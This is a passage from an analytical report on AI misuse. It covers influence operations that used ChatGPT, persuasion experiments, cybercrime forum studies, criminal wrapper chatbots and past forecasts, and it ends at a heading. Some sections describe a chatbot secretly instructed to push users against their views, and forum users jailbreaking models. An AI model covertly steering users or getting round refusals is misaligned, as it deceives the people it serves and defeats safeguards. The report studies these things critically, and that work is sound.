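OpenAI's reports on the accounts it bans show what propagandists want from a language model. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an address in Israel and a list of famous experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The institute also published an index of national sovereignty that rated Russia favorably.

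The operators, who were very likely in Russia, mainly asked ChatGPT for social media posts promoting the institute, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They also had it draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at countries such as Germany and the United States. OpenAI's models did not write the articles or the reports based on the index.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that probably came from China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The other, which is also the subject of OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), attacked American trade policy with cartoons of Donald Trump and short comments, often ordered in bulk.

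The table compares the three campaigns. The categories come from Nimmo's six-step scale of how far an operation spreads.

| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute (Russia, August 2026) | Posts promoting the institute | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each; low end of category three |
| Data centres (China, June 2026) | Comments and images | No meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts |
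| Tariffs (China, June 2026) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement; category one |

In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). Such refusals offer limited protection because operators may use several models for different parts of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

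OpenAI also has a stake in what it publishes. Accounts connected to the tariffs campaign spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, and the other Chinese campaign attacked the data centres its business needs. OpenAI also benefits from finding that such campaigns had little impact, because this makes its products look harmless.

Graphika, which does not sell a chatbot, reached much the same conclusion in *Cheap Tricks*. The report found that operations using AI still reach few genuine users and often produce material with poor grammar, watermarked faces and stiff synthetic presenters. It judges earlier expectations of more sophisticated campaigns "largely overstated". Careless mass production also predates these tools. Nimmo and Gleicher (2023), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*, described how covert Russian operations turned to large volumes of very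 low-quality material after the invasion of Ukraine. They added that the private firms behind the largest operations had an interest in exaggerating their success to paying clients.

The next table sets out the four dates for faces and for text.

| | Generated faces | Chatbot text |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap availability | February 2019 | November 2022 |
| First documented use | December 2019 | By April 2023 (fox8); September 2023 (DC Weekly) |
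| Common use | By 2022 | Share unknown |
| Measured rise in harm | None | None |

Fake accounts were using AI-generated faces and text within a year of each becoming available. Some operators may well have started earlier, because the first documented use of generated text comes from two operators who left the chatbot's own remarks in their posts.

### How persuasive AI can be

These campaigns have had modest results, but language models have been persuasive in experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved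 opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

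In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and one with a professional fundraiser by 7 pence.

The AI was more persuasive because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion also rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true.

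Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers repeated the offer after about four and a half months.

In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, these experiments measure performance, and a propagandist would struggle to match their conditions. The AI's advantage came from writing long replies to people who were paid to read them. Its conversations averaged 37 factual claims, too many for a comment under a stranger's post. A model that writes 50-word comments may be no more persuasive than a competent human, though it costs far less.

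Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid people to use it for four weeks and then for another eight. For the second period, they divided 3,160 of the users into three groups. The first group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

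Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7, which includes zero), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the topic. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page after five weeks.

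Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, however. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot's argument at all by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard it as a result, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. So missed exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and weaker exposure for a factor of about five. The chatbot's remarks on the policy had a median length of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one. Even so, users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

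This experiment tests what a chatbot's maker could do to its own users. People who run fake accounts don't have the maker's daily contact with users, but they can join a discussion that is already about their subject.

### Whether reach is the limit

Reach can mean how many people see a message or how many pay attention to it for any length of time. Many people saw the Internet Research Agency's messages, but Eady and colleagues found no sign that its tweets changed people's views, so more impressions would probably not have helped it much.

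The second kind is scarce. To get 1,000 people to support a policy they would otherwise not support, a propagandist would need about 4,800 open conversations, at 21 percentage points per conversation. If 14% of the effect survives for several months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for the AI, having 1,000 additional supporters at that point would take about 34,000. A model could write its side of all of them cheaply, but if only one stranger in 1,000 agrees to a long political discussion with an unknown account, the propagandist has to approach 34 million people, and platforms look for accounts that do this. This calculation combines two experiments with an invented response rate, so it gives only a sense of scale.

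Hackenburg and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own results. They point out that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how well it persuades, so exposure may matter more than quality. They also doubt that people will often spend 14 minutes on such conversations unless someone pays them.

The yacht story is the best counterexample, because an operation does not have to hold anyone's attention for long if prominent people repeat its claims. AI-generated text could help by letting operators plant more stories in the hope that one catches on. If each story had the same small chance of catching on, 2.4 times as many stories would produce roughly 2.4 times as many successes. At DC Weekly, though, the known increase was in everyday articles, and the operators wrote the invented stories with more care. The chance per story would also fall if many operations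 competed for the same few sympathetic politicians.

On balance, the evidence suggests that a shortage of persuasive text did not hold these operations back. They already had human writers or could copy what they needed, and language models have mostly helped them produce more content that few genuine users were reading.

### AI agents in groups

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could help influence operations build audiences, which mostly takes labour. The Internet Research Agency used a team of 400 to produce its posts and personas, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Agents could maintain thousands of such personas at once, each with its own interests and memory of earlier exchanges, and wait months before raising a political subject.

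Agents could also hold long conversations, where AI persuades best. A debate champion can talk to only one person at a time, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for users to bring up money or work. A group of agents could search for people already arguing about a subject and reply to all of them. Even if few people responded, the agents would have more conversations than any human team could afford.

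Agents working together could also make a fringe opinion look popular, an advantage a single chatbot lacks. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Propagandists have long exploited this by posting the same message from many accounts, but the copying is easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when a model rewords the message for each account. The opinion would then seem to come from many independent people.

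Detection might also get harder. Yang and Menczer, who were already expecting fully autonomous accounts in 2023, could connect the fox8 accounts because they shared links and followed one another in an unnaturally regular pattern. More capable agents could vary this pattern, and tools that judge accounts one by one had already failed to detect fox8.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. Hackenburg and colleagues write that covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public, citing a September 2026 threat report by Anthropic among other sources.

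The argument is persuasive about cost but weaker about detection. Agents need accounts, and platforms can demand a phone number or proof of identity for each one. Accounts that promote the same message also have to share something detectable, such as a topic, a link or a burst of activity. Operators can make this harder to detect by varying the accounts more, but then each account spends less time on the message. The people easiest to find in political discussions are also among the hardest to persuade, because they tend to have firm views. Other campaigns would have agents too, making it harder to get strangers' attention.

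Agents would make the biggest difference by holding long conversations in private messages and small groups, where outsiders can see little. The views and follower counts in OpenAI's reports would not capture an influence operation conducted this way. Platforms could look for one by recording how many genuine users exchanged more than a few messages with the accounts in each network they remove. A sharp rise in that number would be the clearest early sign that agents were helping influence operations get the attention they had lacked.

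## Cybercrime forums after ChatGPT

Many cybercriminals discuss their methods in public, while people who run covert propaganda rarely do. On underground forums, cybercriminals trade tools, ask for help, boast and complain. Researchers have collected these posts for years, and the posts give a fairly direct view of how ordinary cybercriminals responded to ChatGPT.

### Reading the forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas, uses an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that holds more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. The title refers to two imagined futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person can buy and run a package of AI agents that does the work of a whole criminal gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI to write code and the market fills with shoddy products, but the business otherwise stays much the same.

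The researchers searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "model", and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because one matching word anywhere in a thread was enough to include it. They then ran a topic model, software that groups texts with similar meanings. They judged 11 of the resulting 122 topics to be about AI, and these never had more than 100 threads a month. The true number was probably higher, since the software could not assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads from six boards devoted to AI.

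Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant. The rest were longer and more detailed than the random threads, but were misleading on their own because they left out some of the most common uses of AI.

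Dupont and colleagues used a smaller sample but reached more exclusive forums. They searched a security company's collection for January to July 2025, found 12,707 threads and kept 163 conversations, which involved 1,661 participants on 21 forums. Of these conversations, 73 came from XSS and Exploit, which they class among the elite forums that admit people only by invitation or after vetting. They left out threads on AI-made pornography and automated cryptocurrency investing, so their sample includes little of the low-level money-making that takes up much of the Cambridge data.

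### Experts gained more than beginners

Both studies found that AI mainly helped people who already had skills. Someone who can't program doesn't know what to ask for or which part of the answer is wrong. Hughes and colleagues found users who saved time on ordinary programming, often for their day jobs or hobbies, but no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw or make malware harder to detect. When one user posted a recipe for using a model to hide malware, another replied that such malware would let a security analyst finish his day's work in an hour.

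Beginners already had ready-made scripts. Many also came to the forums as much for company and status as for instruction, and a chatbot offers little company or status.

Users of the elite forums had doubts too. Worries and scepticism made up 17.6% of the themes that Dupont and colleagues recorded. Some users thought AI code was too unreliable for serious work, and others feared that AI companies would pass their questions to the police. One seller assured buyers that his program was not AI-generated. Dupont and colleagues concluded that, in the first half of 2025, criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity.

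They also cite a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management as an example of how far industry claims can depart from this. The report said that 80% of ransomware was AI-enabled, and experienced security professionals quickly debunked it.

### Bots, search spam and romance fraud

AI was more useful in businesses that already depended on volume. One was search-engine spam, in which people build websites, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertising. Spammers used language models to write the pages. One user described copying the details of local doctors from directory sites and having a model turn them into sentences, which gave him hundreds of pages that looked less like copied data. Others ran social media bots or sold e-books written largely by ChatGPT, often earning a few hundred dollars a week. People still had to edit the text and introduce it slowly enough to avoid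 bans.

Romance fraudsters used AI to write messages, make pictures and clone voices. One user said he answered customers with voice messages in a cloned voice and occasionally made a live video call with a faked face. Dupont and colleagues also found that AI seemed more promising for scams than for malware. Users on the forums they studied discussed rehearsing a deception with a chatbot and running call centres where software suggests arguments to the caller.

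These uses fit the measured rise in machine-written spam, but the forum posts also show that profits often fell. Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries, and many people asked chatbots instead of searching, so spam websites got fewer visitors. Their owners responded by making even more pages. Some romance fraudsters complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots, and that exposure to generated content had made the remaining targets more suspicious. A few therefore advertised that customers would be talking to a real person, and charged more.

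This is what Anderson and colleagues call saturation. If a spammer doubles his output because each page earns half as much, his income stays the same, but search engine users have to sort through more junk. The posts aren't enough to measure how much the total harm changed.

### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, sellers began advertising chatbots made for crime. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reports that the company had found ten by November 2023, including WormGPT and FraudGPT. Over the next year, Sophos found only three more on the forums it checked. One had a dead link, one was unfinished, and a user dismissed the third as no different from normal ChatGPT.

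Most of these products were wrappers. The seller set up a web page or Telegram account, passed customers' questions to a model that someone else had built, and returned the answers. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 such services, which according to Hughes and colleagues ran on only eight underlying systems. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for products based on uncensored models and found 32 forum listings, 62.5% of which promoted applications such as WormGPT and NanoGPT. Both were advertised as running on GPT-J-6B, a small model that has been free to download since 2021.

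When the developers of one much-publicised product closed it, they said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They complained that the press had made it sound dangerous. The quotation is in the wording of Hughes and colleagues, who alter quotations to protect forum users.

Criminals had far too little money and expertise to build a leading model themselves. A wrapper is cheap to make, so competitors can copy it within days and buyers can make their own. Some listings in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were instructions for making one. Buyers also had to trust the seller. Users of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied said such a service could be a police trap or could steal the data customers entered.

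Dupont and colleagues found 27 criminal AI products in the conversations they studied, and 21 of them came up only once or twice. WormGPT came up the most of these, in 13 threads, but several users called it a scam or a thing of the past. ChatGPT came up in 32 threads.

Wrappers can still be harmful. *Malla* describes getting some of them to produce phishing emails and basic attack code in 2023. The Russian technology site CNews reported in *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (December 2026) that sellers were still offering ordinary models to novice attackers as hacking software, with subscriptions typically priced at $20 to $50.

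It is hard to date the adoption of criminal chatbots. Criminals routinely sold them as a service by late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, and by one definition that counts as common use. But Hughes and colleagues found very few people who said the chatbots had helped them. Most posts asked for free access, speculated about the future or expressed delight that the chatbot would discuss crime at all.

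### What safeguards cost criminals

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and forum users put a lot of effort into getting around these refusals. Hughes and colleagues found that users had early successes but became frustrated after late 2024. Methods that worked became hard to find and usually lasted between a few days and a week. Many users turned to models they could run on their own computers, but these were slower and less capable, and didn't improve over time.

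The researchers, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, concluded that safeguards work even though determined people can defeat them. A criminal business needs a method that keeps working, because replacing one that fails every week uses up some of the labour it saves.

Hughes and colleagues also draw evidence from image tools. In 2023 one forum user charged $1 a picture to make fake nude images of women. Such a service would have had few customers if mainstream tools had made the images on request. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, did let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services to measure how well safeguards work. Prices would also fall as image software got cheaper, so they would need to be compared with the prices of a similar but permitted service.

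Safeguards matter much less for the most widespread uses. Criminals don't need to bypass anything to get a blog post, a website template or a script that sorts email, because there is no reason for a model to refuse these requests. Companies can still ban accounts and limit usage, but this has created a trade in access. Dupont and colleagues saw a seller offering Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers who offered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and buyers who then needed help with basic setup.

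### AI coding becomes ordinary

The Cambridge researchers later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. Matching threads appeared about four times as often in the last seven months as before, if the two searches covered the same forums, but the archive may also have grown. The researchers read 575 threads from the new sample. A language model had picked 548 of them, so this set leans even more towards coding than the first set they read.

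From January 2026, forum users adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. This was a little over three years after ChatGPT's release, but very soon after the improved models that prompted the change came out.

Most of the code was still generic. Users built websites and scripts for illegal businesses but seldom malware, and beginners complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools. Many people announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Prices for programming work fell, and some fraudsters took low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income. AI coding gave few people an advantage because everyone had it.

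Criminals used AI agents mainly for dull administrative work and for running bots. They also discussed farms of real mobile phones far more often, because platforms had begun to check which device an account used. An agent can write posts for a thousand accounts, but criminals still need phones to pass these checks.

Security companies described the market in similar terms. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that attackers were using AI to speed up routine tasks and were not embracing the fully autonomous hacking that had been expected. Sandle's *AI-as-a-service* (2026) reported that criminals were sharing prompts, tools and access to expand existing kinds of fraud.

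Forum users also worried about their own jobs. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports the same fear from an analysis by Sophos. Hughes and colleagues think layoffs could become AI's most important effect on cybercrime if they push skilled programmers into fraud. This is still a forecast, because their data show that forum users are anxious but don't show laid-off programmers turning to fraud.

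### A rise in reports after November 2022

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, reached a much more alarming conclusion from a different kind of evidence. They compared reports made before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report the internet addresses of computers that attack them, and Chainabuse, where cryptocurrency users report scams.

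Their method, interrupted time series analysis, fits a straight line to the weeks before an event and tests whether the line jumps or changes slope afterwards. The equation is

*Y* = β₀ + β₁ × *time* + β₂ × *after* + β₃ × *weeks since release* + error.

*Y* is the number of reports in a week, and *time* counts weeks from the start of the data. *After* is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, so β₂ measures the jump. β₁ is the slope before the release, and β₃ is the change in slope.

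The table combines their coefficients into more readable figures.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data begin | January 2022 | January 2021 |
| Data end | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Weekly reports just before release (fitted) | about 4.6 million | about 950 |
| Jump at release | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| Weekly change before release | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Weekly change after release | −2,560 | +14.4 |

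Both jumps are too large to be random noise under the model's assumptions. They also held up in a second analysis, which allowed for neighbouring weeks tending to resemble each other. The changes in slope are much less certain. The increase in slope for cryptocurrency scams was no longer distinguishable from zero once the researchers controlled for the price of Bitcoin.

The later decline in malicious addresses adds up over time, although Luu and Samuel call it trivial because 16,670 a week is small beside the initial gap of 1.12 million above the old trend. At that rate, the gap would have shrunk to about 320,000 by the end of the data and disappeared after 67 weeks. The estimate of the decline is imprecise, so the gap may instead have persisted.

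A further problem with the Chainabuse regression is that its fitted values add up to about 163,000. In a regression of this type, they should add up to the number of reports in the dataset, which is 281,115.

It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT caused the jumps, because the method attributes any change around the chosen date to the event the researcher has in mind. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, went bankrupt 19 days before ChatGPT's release, which left many anxious customers for fraudsters to target. The model cannot separate the effects of the two events.

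Changes in reporting could also produce a jump. Chainabuse opened on 18 May 2022, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022), so about 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release came before the site existed. Reports from those weeks must have come from elsewhere or been submitted later. By October 2023 the site had received nearly 500,000 reports, according to TRM Labs (2023). A new site receives more reports as people hear of it, even if the number of scams stays the same.

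AbuseIPDB has a similar weakness, because organisations can connect their security software to it, and each new connection can add reports. It also counts addresses rather than crimes, so one botnet the size of Kimwolf could account for an increase of a million addresses.

Machine-written spam rose steadily over more than two years, and the Cambridge researchers saw talk of WormGPT and similar products increase only some months after ChatGPT's release. This timing also makes it unlikely that a chatbot beginners found hard to use increased the world's reported attacks by a quarter so quickly.

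Luu and Samuel advise caution about causes and note that a control series, which they did not use, would strengthen the method. A good control would be an attack that chatbots can hardly help with, such as floods of junk traffic from existing botnets. If reports of those jumped by as much, ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation. Another check would be to run the same analysis for dates with no relevant event and see how often it finds a jump.

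Dupont and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis that AI tools greatly increase the scale and profits of online scams. They caution that the finding may apply only to a small group of innovators. Large operations may also be more likely to buy AI tools, and they would earn more than small ones even without them.

### Would successful criminals post?

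If people with a profitable method keep it to themselves, the posts that forum studies analyze may come mostly from those who failed. A forum user in the Cambridge data made this argument in 2023, saying that the few who succeed avoid attention while the mediocre majority give up or present themselves as gurus.

Hughes and colleagues accept that their archive misses closed groups and that some criminals may have found real uses for AI in private. But they argue that a tool that worked would still have created a visible market in products, services and tutorials, because sellers would profit and anyone who could show that AI had made them a better hacker would gain status. They found no such market for running botnets, attack services or money laundering with AI.

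Earlier tools give this reply some support. A relay phishing kit was on sale within months of the first known attacks, and Mirai's code was public within two months of the botnet's rapid growth. But Storm's operators seem to have run their own pharmacy campaign, and an outsider could not have learned from a forum how much it earned. The reply is therefore stronger for tools, which their makers can profit from selling, than for methods, which lose value when copied.

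A drop in discussion is also ambiguous within the Cambridge study. Talk about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suggest that users stopped discussing it because it worked. Talk about criminal chatbots declined too, but there they infer failure, because users had reported successes with articles but not with the chatbots. Thread counts alone cannot distinguish a tool that users have mastered from one they have abandoned.

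Dupont and colleagues found an emerging market for AI tools on the elite forums, though the Cambridge forums had little of this kind. In May 2025 a seller on Exploit advertised software that would phone victims in several languages and talk to them like a person. Other sellers offered to set up private models for customers. Buyers were wary, and the advertisements don't show that the products worked.

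By late 2026 more such products were on sale. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers an autonomous hacking tool that the security company Bitsight found for sale on criminal forums. The tool ran on stolen access to AI companies' models. The article also reports a 67% rise in talk of AI agents. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study that found criminals using agents to carry out attack campaigns. *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026) cites a ransomware-defence company that reported a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web.

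All three reports rely on companies that sell protection, and a rise in talk or advertisements is weak evidence, as WormGPT showed. But the Cambridge researchers said a market in working tools would change their minds. The University of Edinburgh published Collier's advice to industry, "don't panic yet", in May 2026, five months before the Bitsight tool appeared.

Forum records could show whether the new tools work. Sophos describes how buyers who feel cheated can open a public dispute, which the forum's moderators judge. Researchers could compare disputes over AI hacking tools with disputes over ordinary malware, and check whether the sellers are still in business a year later. Repeat customers and few complaints would be much better evidence of uplift than advertisements.

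## Forecasts of AI-assisted manipulation and what happened

Researchers and governments forecast AI-assisted fraud and propaganda years before ChatGPT. They were mostly right about which uses would come first but less reliable about when a use would become common. Their claims about harm were rarely specific enough for later evidence to contradict.

A claim is too vague to score if no possible outcome by its deadline would have proved it wrong. "AI may make phishing more effective" is one example. Claims about first use, common use and harm each need their own score.

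### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecasts ran to February 2023. Herley had described attackers as choosing between reaching many people and tailoring the message. Brundage and colleagues' main claim about manipulation was that AI could do the research behind spear phishing, so they expected tailored attacks to become more common relative to bulk ones. They also expected fraudsters to impersonate people with synthetic voices, and thought chatbots might eventually pose as someone on a video call.

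Voice cloning became cheap for the public just before the deadline, so the forecast of cloned voices was roughly on time. The faked video call at Arup followed a year later. There is no sign that tailored phishing had become the most common kind by the deadline. Automating it became cheap only around 2024, and Barracuda estimates that tailored phishing is a tiny share of phishing emails.

Brundage and colleagues can fairly point out that they said their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", and that their five years applied to what the technology could do rather than to what criminals would do with it. By that standard they did well. But they expected these changes only "absent the development of adequate defenses", which makes their main claim hard to test, since anyone can attribute a missing wave of attacks to adequate defences.

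Brundage and colleagues also cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. That forecast is too vague to score, because a single attacker using AI in secret would make it true. Brundage and colleagues knew of no documented case of attackers using AI at the time, and they pointed out that investigators may be unable to tell a phishing campaign run with AI from one run by hand or with simple automation.

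In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse. It published the smallest version in February and the largest, about 12 times the size, nine months later.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported little sign of such misuse. OpenAI had monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Like later forum studies, this monitoring would miss intelligence services, which don't plan operations on public forums. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model explains little of the apparent lack of misuse,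 because students at Brown University published a similar model in the meantime.

The paper's forecast of what would come next was better. GPT-2 could not reliably produce convincing template messages without a lot of human checking, and Solaiman and colleagues expected this to give someone a reason to build a public service that generated text at scale. They compared such a service to the DeepFakes app and LOIC, a program for flooding websites with traffic, because easy tools like these can let unskilled people do harm. They called the threat substantial but its timing hard to predict.

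ChatGPT arrived three years later, and what followed suggests they were right that ease of use matters. Free downloadable models already existed, but criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and a boom in machine-written spam came only after ChatGPT. Their expectation about unskilled people has held up less well, since already skilled members of cybercrime forums gained the most.

Aksela, Marchal and colleagues at the security company WithSecure wrote *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2022) for Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, which published it two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They expected attackers to use AI within two years for impersonation, spear phishing, choosing targets and building fake personas, and in two to five years for mining public information and automating whole campaigns. They also predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become more widespread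 among less skilled attackers within five years.

They reasoned that AI would help first with the early steps of an attack. Those steps mostly target people, and AI had become good at imitating people because the internet is full of examples of how they write and speak. For these steps, the attacker can also run the model on his own computers and retry until an attempt works. Later steps take place inside the victim's network, where a failed attempt can set off an alarm.

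The forecast was right about its first deadline, at least for first use. By December 2024 fraudsters had used faked voices and video, and were using language models to write a growing share of the messages in business email compromise. Aksela and colleagues underestimated how well AI could research targets. They thought software would struggle to pick out the relevant facts from public data, but the agent that Heiding and colleagues built with a 2024 model did this well. Aksela and colleagues also expected conventional attacks to become obsolete, which looks wrong so far, because most attacks on logins are still password guesses.

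They also explained why impersonation was the only kind of AI-enabled attack with confirmed cases. A cloned voice is evidence of AI use, but a well-chosen target doesn't show how the attacker chose it. Forecasts of impersonation are therefore easier to confirm than other forecasts, whether or not attackers use AI more often for impersonation.

### Two views of AI propaganda

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, drew on a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. They were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but they set no dates and described their technical projections as "not intended as explicit forecasts". The seven changes they listed can still be compared with what happened.

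| Expected change | What followed |
|---|---|
| More propagandists, of more kinds | Unknown, because counts of operations depend on how hard researchers look |
| Propaganda firms for hire become more important | Unknown; such firms were already working in 48 countries in 2020 |
| Campaigns grow in scale | Yes: DC Weekly's output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and Operation Overload's nearly quadrupled |
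| Existing methods become more efficient | Yes: operators used models to translate, reword and slant other people's articles |
| New tactics, such as one-to-one chatbots | Researchers cited reports of these in 2026 |
| Messages become more persuasive | Not at DC Weekly, where generated articles did no better than copied ones |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Partly: software missed the fox8 accounts, but investigators still find networks by their behaviour |

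The forecasts were most clearly right about output and efficiency and most clearly wrong about persuasion, which matters more for harm. The evidence that they were wrong about persuasion comes from a single website.

Goldstein and colleagues also wrote that easy tools for generating text would probably bring an earlier and broader rise in machine-written propaganda. They noted that no free tool of this kind existed in 2022, but ChatGPT was already available when they published in January 2023. Fox8 and DC Weekly both adopted AI-written text within a year of ChatGPT's release, but nobody knows what share of influence operations did the same.

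Their argument about cost shows why some propagandists had less to gain than others. Suppose a person can write *L*ₕ posts an hour or review *L*ᵣ machine-written ones, and a share *p* of the machine's posts are usable. The reviewer has to read 1/*p* posts to find a usable one. If running the model costs almost nothing, it saves money when

*L*ᵣ / *L*ₕ > 1/*p*.

If one generated post in five is usable, the model saves labour when a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. This is a modest requirement, and a better model makes it easier to meet. But the formula applies only if the operator would otherwise write the posts. An operator who copies articles may be able to paste them as fast as he could review generated ones, in which case the ratio is 1 and the model never saves labour. DC Weekly was in this position, so a model must have appealed to it for another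 reason, such as producing text that cannot be traced with a search engine.

Goldstein and colleagues also drew on a demonstration from October 2019, when a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell the comments from human ones. The researchers argued that if one student could do this, political actors probably could too. That is reasonable, but the student did not have to find an audience, as most propagandists do, because the state had asked the public for comments.

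In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown because the audience for false stories is limited. People who want such stories can already find far more than they can read, so a larger supply should change little. Most other people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Personalised messages would still have to reach people, which costs more than writing the messages.

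On quality, they calculated that because reliable content is so much more common than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. For example, if people read 50 reliable articles for every misleading one and AI raised reliable reading by 10%, they would read five more reliable articles, and misleading reading would have to rise by 500% to match. But the balance between the two is an odd measure of harm, since other people reading more news doesn't protect someone who believes a false claim about a vaccine.

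Events since then fit the view of Simon and colleagues. OpenAI and Graphika both found that AI-assisted operations reached few real users. Simon and Altay later repeated the argument for elections in *Generative AI and elections*. But the original argument is too vague to score, because Simon and colleagues gave no deadline and did not say how much AI misinformation would have proved them wrong. They also limited it to wealthy democracies, and listed scams and identity theft among the problems that a panic over misinformation might overshadow, so it is not evidence that fears of AI-assisted fraud are overblown.

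In 2023 the sceptics deliberately set aside the possibility that a chatbot might pose as a person, form a relationship with someone and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". In later experiments, AI persuaded people best in long conversations. If the sceptics turn out to be wrong about propaganda, such chatbots are the most likely reason.

### The British assessments

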